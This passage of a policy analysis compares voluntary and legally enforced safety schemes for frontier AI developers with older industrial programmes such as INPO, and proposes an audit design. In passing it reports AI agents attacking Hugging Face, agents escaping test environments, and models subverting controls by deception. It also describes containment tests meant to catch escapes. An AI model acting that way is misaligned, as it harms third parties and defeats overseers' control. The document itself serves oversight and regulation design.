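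Following the NIST framework is therefore not enough, because the company must also find the problem. The defence resembles the EPA's penalty relief for companies that check themselves for violations, except that Texas does not require a company to report the violation to the state to qualify. The defence doesn't apply to a lawsuit by an injured person. It is also a weak reason to adopt the framework, since a company that never meant to do anything the law forbids has little to fear from it.

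Court records would be a poor guide to how often companies rely on this provision, because the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and many disputes could end before anyone needs the defence. It would be more informative to compare changes in how companies test their systems with changes at firms that do no business in Texas.

### What signing the EU code gains a developer

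The European Union combines a voluntary code with mandatory duties. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure their models. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these duties.

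Articles 53 and 55 of the Act let a provider rely on the code to show that it complies, until formal European standards exist. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that providers that haven't signed may receive more requests for information. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a provider made under the code.

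When these duties began in August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still had to obey the Act. In the earlier model, a company that stays out of a scheme bears no cost or risk. Under the Act, it still has to pay for safety work, so even a modest reward, such as knowing what the regulator will accept, can make signing worthwhile.

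The safety chapter also requires more than documents. Signatories with the most powerful models must, with some exceptions, have independent outsiders evaluate those models. One exception applies when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. This could matter a great deal while there are so few qualified evaluators.

The Commission said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to fine providers. Four months is too short to establish whether it treats signatories more leniently than other providers, or whether they would deserve it. Any difference between signatories and Meta could also be a selection effect.

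### California and Illinois make developers keep their word

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares it with similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three laws define a large developer as one that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

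A promise in a framework is therefore no longer voluntary once a company has made it, but the company still chooses what to promise. The law gives the company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every month and another promises to test them "as appropriate". If both skip three months, the first has plainly broken its framework, but the second may not have.

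Illinois adds the check that California lacks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the signing of SB 315 to 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it has substantially complied with the law. Latham & Watkins describe the main terms:

- The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
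- The report must explain any material departure from the law and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.
- Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 contained the same requirement, that large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, but legislators removed it. The committee listed several other California AI bills that had lost their audit requirements or had never become law.

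The Illinois audit should make it harder for a developer to publish a framework and not follow it, because an auditor will compare the developer's records with its promises. But, as with ISO 14001, the company sets its own targets, so a developer that sets a very high threshold for danger and never reaches it could pass the audit every year.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that only just qualifies as large. With no reward for good standing, the condition in the earlier model becomes p × F ≥ s. So the maximum first fine would not make a $2 million safety measure worthwhile, even if the state were certain to catch the company. A company that broke several rules could face several fines, and bad publicity might cost it more than any fine. Under the EU's law, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion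 could face a fine of up to €600 million.

An earlier text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Such a rule directly targets the gap between what a developer says and what it does, but enforcing it still requires evidence from inside the company.

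### How a state could check the claims

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Developers know more than the state about managing the risks, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. The approach is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, because regulating too early could entrench bad rules and waiting too long could leave the public exposed.

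Singer and colleagues think California will need a stronger system of outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. They also identify choices the state still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be. Detail matters because officials can hardly check a vague promise.

Officials can compare incident reports with a company's assurances. A developer that describes its monitoring as continuous, for example, should be able to say when an escaped agent first appeared in its logs. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

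But the definition of an incident leaves a large gap. Under the Illinois law, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that subverts its developer's controls by deception also counts, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report a similar one. States that want to learn from near misses will need to require broader reporting.

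Employees can also reveal what developers do. Latham & Watkins note that the Illinois law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel for them. A worker who has seen a team skip a test can tell the state about it even if no published document mentions it. This kind of protection may be especially useful in California, where audits are not required.

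### The case for private verification

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) They propose that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

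Dean Ball (2025), who has since joined OpenAI, proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that opted in and met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. Ball argues that courts are poorly suited to setting standards for frontier AI because they work slowly and decide one case at a time.

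Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, pursued a similar idea in California. Academics and other experts who supported the 2025 draft told the Senate committee that independent specialists could update safety standards as the technology changed, while remaining accountable to the government. A safe harbour could also attract companies that would otherwise lobby against regulation, and give small developers a clear target.

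Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a company can choose its regulator but must have one. Ball's plan and the first version of SB 813 rely on legal protection to attract companies, so the protection has to be generous enough to matter. Critics of safe harbours object most to that generosity.

### Whether auditors would compete on leniency

The Senate committee warned of a "race to the bottom" if certifying bodies lowered their standards to win clients. The false reports in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors, support this concern.

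Supporters can answer that the state controls who may certify. Under the 2025 draft, the attorney general could have revoked a body's designation if a product it certified caused significant harm. That risk would have given the body a reason to be careful, but revocation would have come only after the harm, and a lenient body could have earned fees for years before then. The draft also barred the attorney general from changing a body's plan and left the body to audit its own independence.

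There might also be too few auditors for much competition. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, itself included, could qualify under the 2025 draft. The Assembly committee quotes industry groups calling the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", and Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of people who understand both frontier models and formal auditing. Scarcity gives auditors more freedom to be strict, but it also makes it harder for a state to remove a bad one, because there may be no replacement.

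Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they need not depend on any one developer. It would also leave them largely free to publish their concerns, including any about the developer's behavior during the review. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license verifiers and receive their results. Neither proposal includes random repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

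### Who pays when a certified model causes harm

A safe harbour shifts the cost of some accidents from the company to the people it injures. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and two other groups told the Senate committee that this would give companies less reason to make their products safe. The committee also said that a certified company would have little reason to look for dangers beyond the minimum the certificate required. The company might even avoid looking, since knowledge of a danger could be used to prove intent.

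Defenders can point out that lawsuits are an imperfect safeguard too. An injured person may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth, so its victims would not be fully compensated even if they won. These problems are reasons to add inspections or compulsory insurance, but they don't justify excusing a company from paying when the injured person can prove carelessness and the company has the money.

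Limiting the protection answers more of the objection. Ball's version would protect a developer only from liability for misuse by customers, so the developer could still be liable for other harm its model caused. The rebuttable presumption in the April 2025 amendment would have protected a careful developer from a weak claim while letting an injured person win with good evidence. How well it worked would have depended on how much evidence a judge demanded and whether the injured person could obtain the developer's internal records.

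The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* raised a different concern about the 2025 draft, warning legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies are making a genuine effort. If a court treats today's standard as proof of reasonable care, companies may have little reason to improve on it, even after researchers find a better one.

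### Whether enforcement weakens the promises

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise may make weaker promises. The Senate committee's objection to safe harbours applies in a different form to SB 53, because a careful lawyer would advise a developer to remove any commitment it might not meet. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it attributed the change to competition, so the timing doesn't show that the law was responsible.

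States can discourage such retreats by requiring developers to disclose them. Under the Illinois law, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and California has a similar rule. Journalists, customers and rival companies can then compare the two versions. Disclosure works best if someone will punish a developer for weakening its commitments, for example by taking business elsewhere, but there is little sign so far that customers choose AI models on that basis.

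A minimum standard set outside the company would be more reliable, because the developer could not lower it. The EU's code comes closest, since it sets out the same commitments for every signatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee. He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory third-party testing, with the power to block or reverse a release that fails. Under such a standard, developers could still promise more than the minimum, but their promises would no longer determine what the law could enforce.

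## What separates the schemes that changed practice, and what that means for frontier AI

The table compares the older schemes with the main AI pledges. Its last column gives the best estimate of each programme's effect. It includes the Gujarat audits, although they were compulsory.

| Scheme | Entry test | Auditor and payer | Reward | Background threat | Outcome measure | Best estimate of effect |
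|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A letter and a plan | None | Recognition and, unofficially, fewer inspections | Coming air-pollution rules | Federal register of releases | Disputed, from nothing to a cut of over 45% |
| Responsible Care | Trade association membership | None at first, then a firm the member hires | Shared reputation | Stricter law after Bhopal | Federal register, accident reports | Fewer accidents, perhaps more pollution; audits added nothing detectable |
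| ISO 14001 | Management system | Firm the company hires | Customers, sometimes lower penalties | Ordinary inspections | Emissions and compliance records | Some improvement in early US studies, doubted by others |
| OHSAS 18001 | Management system | Firm the company hires | Customers; in Denmark, no routine inspections | Ordinary inspections | Injury records | 20% fewer injuries in the US, no fall in Denmark |
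| Canada's COR | Management system and audit | Safety audit | Cheaper insurance in some provinces | Ordinary inspections | Insurance claims | 14% to 28% fewer lost-time injuries, partly reclassified |
| Gujarat audits | Compulsory | Factory, then a central fund | None | Closure or loss of power | Independent readings | False passes down about 80%, pollution modestly lower |
| Private food audits | A passing score | Firm the supplier hires | Access to retailers | Lawsuits | Outbreaks | Unknown |
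| Performance Track | Clean record and self-chosen goals | Independent audit from 2004 | Praise, low inspection priority | Ordinary inspections | No comparable data on non-members | Unknown |
| OSHA's VPP | Low injury rate and a site visit | OSHA, with volunteers from members | No routine inspections | Ordinary inspections | Employers' own injury records | Unknown |
| Maine 200 and its successor | Many injuries and a promise to cooperate | OSHA | Less chance of inspection | Intensive inspection | Employers' own injury records | Unknown |
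| EPA Audit Policy | A disclosed and corrected violation | The company itself | Lower penalties | Inspections and fines | Toxic releases, compliance records | Improvement, mainly at sites with clean records |
| Clean Industry | Compliance with the law | Firm the plant hires from a state list | At least two years without inspections | Fines | Fines, satellite readings | No large lasting effect on members |
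| Automatic braking | A pledge to equip 95% of cars | Insurers' institute | Publicity, a delayed rule | A federal rule | Share of cars equipped | All 20 companies complied; the pledge's share is unknown |
| Automated-driving self-assessments | A published document | None | A listing | Little | None | No sign of change |
| Blind cords | The industry's own standard | None | A deferred rule | A federal rule | Deaths, cords on sale | Largest change in 2018, under threat of a rule |
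| 2023 AI pledges | A signature | None | Recognition | Possible regulation | None | Unknown |
| AI safety frameworks | A published policy | None at first | Recognition | Possible regulation | None | Many documents, no clear case of a threshold alone stopping work |
| White House Accord | A signature | Firm the developer hires | Recognition | A hint of legislation | None | Too early to say |

### Five conditions that might explain the results

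A precise promise helped in product safety, where anyone could check a car for automatic brakes or a stock blind for a long cord. OHSAS 18001 fits this condition worst, because injuries fell at certified American workplaces even though the standard sets no limit on them. Precision also does little good if the promise is weak. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the institute's standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach.

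An independent outcome measure lets outsiders tell whether a scheme works, which nobody could do for Performance Track or OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. But it does not make companies act on the results. Members of Responsible Care reported their releases to a public register throughout the scheme, yet the best estimate is that membership made their pollution worse.

The evidence for using an auditor whom the company neither chooses nor pays comes mainly from Gujarat. Responsible Care's early code fits that evidence least well. Accidents fell under the code without outside auditors, probably because companies paid for much of the damage themselves. An independent auditor should matter more when outsiders bear the harm, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

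Several failures suggest that voluntary schemes need an active regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Offshore oil allows a rough comparison between regulators, because many of the same companies operated in both American and European waters. According to the National Commission, workers died at more than four times the rate per hour in American waters as in European ones from 2004 to 2009. Automatic braking is a poor fit for this pattern, since carmakers kept their pledge after NHTSA had refused to write a rule. But Europe was making the brakes compulsory, and Congress ordered an American standard before the pledge's deadline.

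Removing members from a voluntary scheme can have little effect. The EPA removed members from Performance Track, but the regulatory benefits they lost were worth very little. Coglianese and Nash judged the scheme's model a poor substitute for conventional regulation. A firm's informal standing among its peers may matter more. The National Commission cites research suggesting that Responsible Care relied less on the threat of expulsion than on executives from leading firms pressing laggards at industry meetings.

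The earlier model explains most of these exceptions. A firm does the work if p(B + F), the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose, is at least s, the cost of the work. Carmakers that skipped the work were almost certain to be found out, so the threat of bad publicity was enough. Responsible Care's members could see each other's emissions but lost little by polluting. Preventing accidents saved them money, so s was low. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on fewer than 20 very different schemes, and nobody has tested it on new ones.

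### How frontier AI differs

Six companies signed the White House Accord, while nearly 1,300 joined 33/50. With so few developers, researchers can't match signatories with similar companies outside the scheme, and an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its income.

The worst harms are also too rare for evaluators to judge a scheme by counting them. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a scheme halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe rises only from 82% to 90%, so evaluators could learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the scheme worked. They would have to count smaller failures, such as agents escaping a test environment, and developers publish no comparable figures for these.

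Many of these failures happen inside the company before release, so a certificate for the finished product would miss them. Standards also go out of date quickly. A three-year certificate, normal for ISO 14001, could outlast several generations of models. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and others say that California will also have to deal with the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research, which would make any fixed test go out of date even faster.

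### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI among older industries. It has few operators, severe accidents are rare, and the warning signs appear inside the plant. In 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards alongside stricter government ones, and two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

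By 2010, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection took a team of about 20 people five to six weeks, including two weeks on site. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest joined from other utilities for that inspection. The team watched plant staff respond to simulated emergencies, and its reports deliberately avoided checklists.

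INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. The plants' mutual insurer saw the grades, which were never made public, and charged better-rated sites less. It also required plants to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight.

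The utilities paid for all this, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial. But each utility paid according to how many reactors it owned, and it could not hire a more lenient inspector. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, calls the arrangement unique because the industry oversees INPO while giving it the authority to press individual members to change. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists its independence from its board, its members and the regulator among the reasons it works.

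INPO used this authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors found serious problems from 1984 on, including staff asleep on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown. A panel that INPO convened condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

The number of automatic emergency shutdowns fell significantly across the industry over INPO's first 30 years. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it and the NRC was inspecting the same plants.

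#### What INPO missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the job, was holding back the pressure. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue for the country's nuclear plants since Three Mile Island.

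The damage had been developing for years. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), Senator George Voinovich said the NRC had concluded that the problem could have been found from 1996 onward. If INPO was already visiting every two years, its teams would have been to the plant about three times before anyone found the hole. INPO keeps its grades secret, so the public can't check how it had rated the plant.

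NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how the plant's own checks failed. During a shutdown in 2000, staff filming the reactor's lid were astonished by "mountains" of acid deposits. They cleaned off some, but workers took the cleaning equipment away after a day, and the lid was reinstalled on schedule. The plant's quality auditors then praised the staff for cleaning it thoroughly, but they had only read a written report and had not looked at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes.

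The NRC had enough information to find the leak, but it regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer" and paid more attention to other plants. It had also accepted the industry's assurances about cracked nozzles without checking several of the assumptions behind them. INPO later blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned utilities that the problem might be more widespread, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The warning was confidential and became public only because someone leaked it to the New York Times.

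The NRC still relies heavily on INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes a former NRC official who says the agency has in effect delegated oversight of some training programmes to INPO. The NRC now plans fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. If a regulator cuts inspections because members police each other well, it has less protection against companies that don't join.

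AI developers would probably have a harder time building an equivalent of INPO than the nuclear utilities had building the original. Outsiders can put pressure on a nuclear plant because it needs a licence and insurance. AI developers are also direct competitors, and few would let a rival's engineers study their unreleased models.

### A scheme for AI developers

The design below is a proposal based on this evidence. Registration would be compulsory for large developers, so that the state has data on all of them. The audit and its reward would be voluntary. Each developer would disclose to the state:

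- the models it is training or using internally, and what its agents have permission to do
- the test results that would make it pause or add safeguards, stated in advance
- every case in which an agent went beyond its permissions, graded on a common scale of severity
- the total hours its agents ran, so that officials can calculate a rate

The state would publish incident rates and the stated thresholds, and keep security details confidential. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, which the 2023 pledges rarely did.

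The auditor would test three things directly, since reading the company's account of its own work failed at Davis-Besse:

1. Evaluations. The auditor repeats a random fifth of the developer's safety tests on the same version of the model, and adds some of its own.
2. Containment. Without warning the monitoring staff, the auditor runs a harmless program that tries to leave a test environment, and records whether anyone notices and how long it takes.
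3. Decisions. The auditor picks serious findings at random from the developer's internal tests and traces each one through messages and meetings to the release. It records whether the finding delayed the model, added a safeguard or changed nothing.

The third test is for decoupling. A company may have a good reason to ignore one finding, but if none of ten findings changes what it does, its testing is probably for show.

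A public body would assign each developer an auditor at random for two or three years. Developers would pay a fixed levy into a common fund, as the utilities do for INPO, and the fund would pay the auditors. A separate team would repeat some of each auditor's work, and auditors whose results were confirmed would earn more. At first there may be too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make much difference. The four organisations assessing OpenAI would also need to declare that work and not take part in OpenAI's audit for a time. INPO attracts experts by matching industry salaries, and the fund would have to do the same.

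The reward would be a presumption in court that the developer took due care, which an injured person could overcome with good evidence. A developer would lose the presumption for any period in which it failed an audit, but would first have 30 days to fix the problem. The scheme would not offer fewer inspections as a reward, because that would lower the chance of detecting problems. Developers might still stay out, as they did with AV STEP, if they thought the presumption was worth less than the exposure.

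### A liability shield at two chances of detection

The opening model shows how a liability shield with weak audits could make safety worse. The figures are invented and assume a complete shield to keep the arithmetic simple. A careless developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, so the reward (B) is 50. Safety work costs 40 (s), documents cost 5 (d), and the penalty for faking compliance is 10 (F). Outside the scheme, safety work would cut expected damages to 8. The table shows the developer's gain or loss from each choice, in millions of dollars a year, compared with staying out and remaining careless.

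| Chance of detection | Joins and does the work | Joins on paper | Stays out and does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 39 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Without the scheme, this developer would do the safety work, because it costs 40 and saves 42 in damages. If the state offers the shield and the chance of detection is 0.1, the developer joins but does not do the work, which is worse than having no scheme. If the chance of detection is 0.7, the developer's best choice is to join and do the work.

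A heavier penalty could make up for weak detection, but if the probability of detection were 0.1, the penalty would have to reach $350 million. The Illinois law caps the fine for a repeat violation at $3 million.

An auditor can raise its chance of catching faked tests by repeating a random sample of a developer's tests. If the developer fakes 5 of its 20 tests and the auditor repeats 4 at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is 72%. If the developer fakes only one, the chance is 20%, so the auditor should repeat the most important tests every time.

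### Evaluating the scheme from its first day

OSHA and the EPA each ran a scheme for years without collecting the data that would have shown whether it worked. An AI scheme could avoid this by making registration compulsory at least a year before the first audit. The state would then have incident records for developers that never joined the scheme, and for the others from before they joined.

With so few developers, the state could randomise within each company, choosing by lot which of a developer's test environments the auditor covers in the first year. A separate team would then run the containment test in every environment. Suppose staff noticed the escaping program in 16 of 20 audited environments and 10 of 20 unaudited ones. That would be encouraging, but a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the audits made no difference, so the state would need more tests, or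 several years of them.

This comparison could also understate the effect, because a developer that improves its monitoring for the auditor may improve it everywhere. The state could also draw lots for the order in which developers start their audits, and see whether each developer's incident rate changes when its audits begin. Rates may rise at first because staff report more, so the unannounced tests would be a better guide than the developers' own counts.

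Before the first audit, the state should publish which results would count as failure. The law should end the reward after four years unless an outside evaluator finds an improvement. Otherwise, officials might judge the scheme by its number of members, as happened with several of the older schemes. Developers that leave or lose their standing should have to keep reporting, which Performance Track's members did not have to do after it closed.
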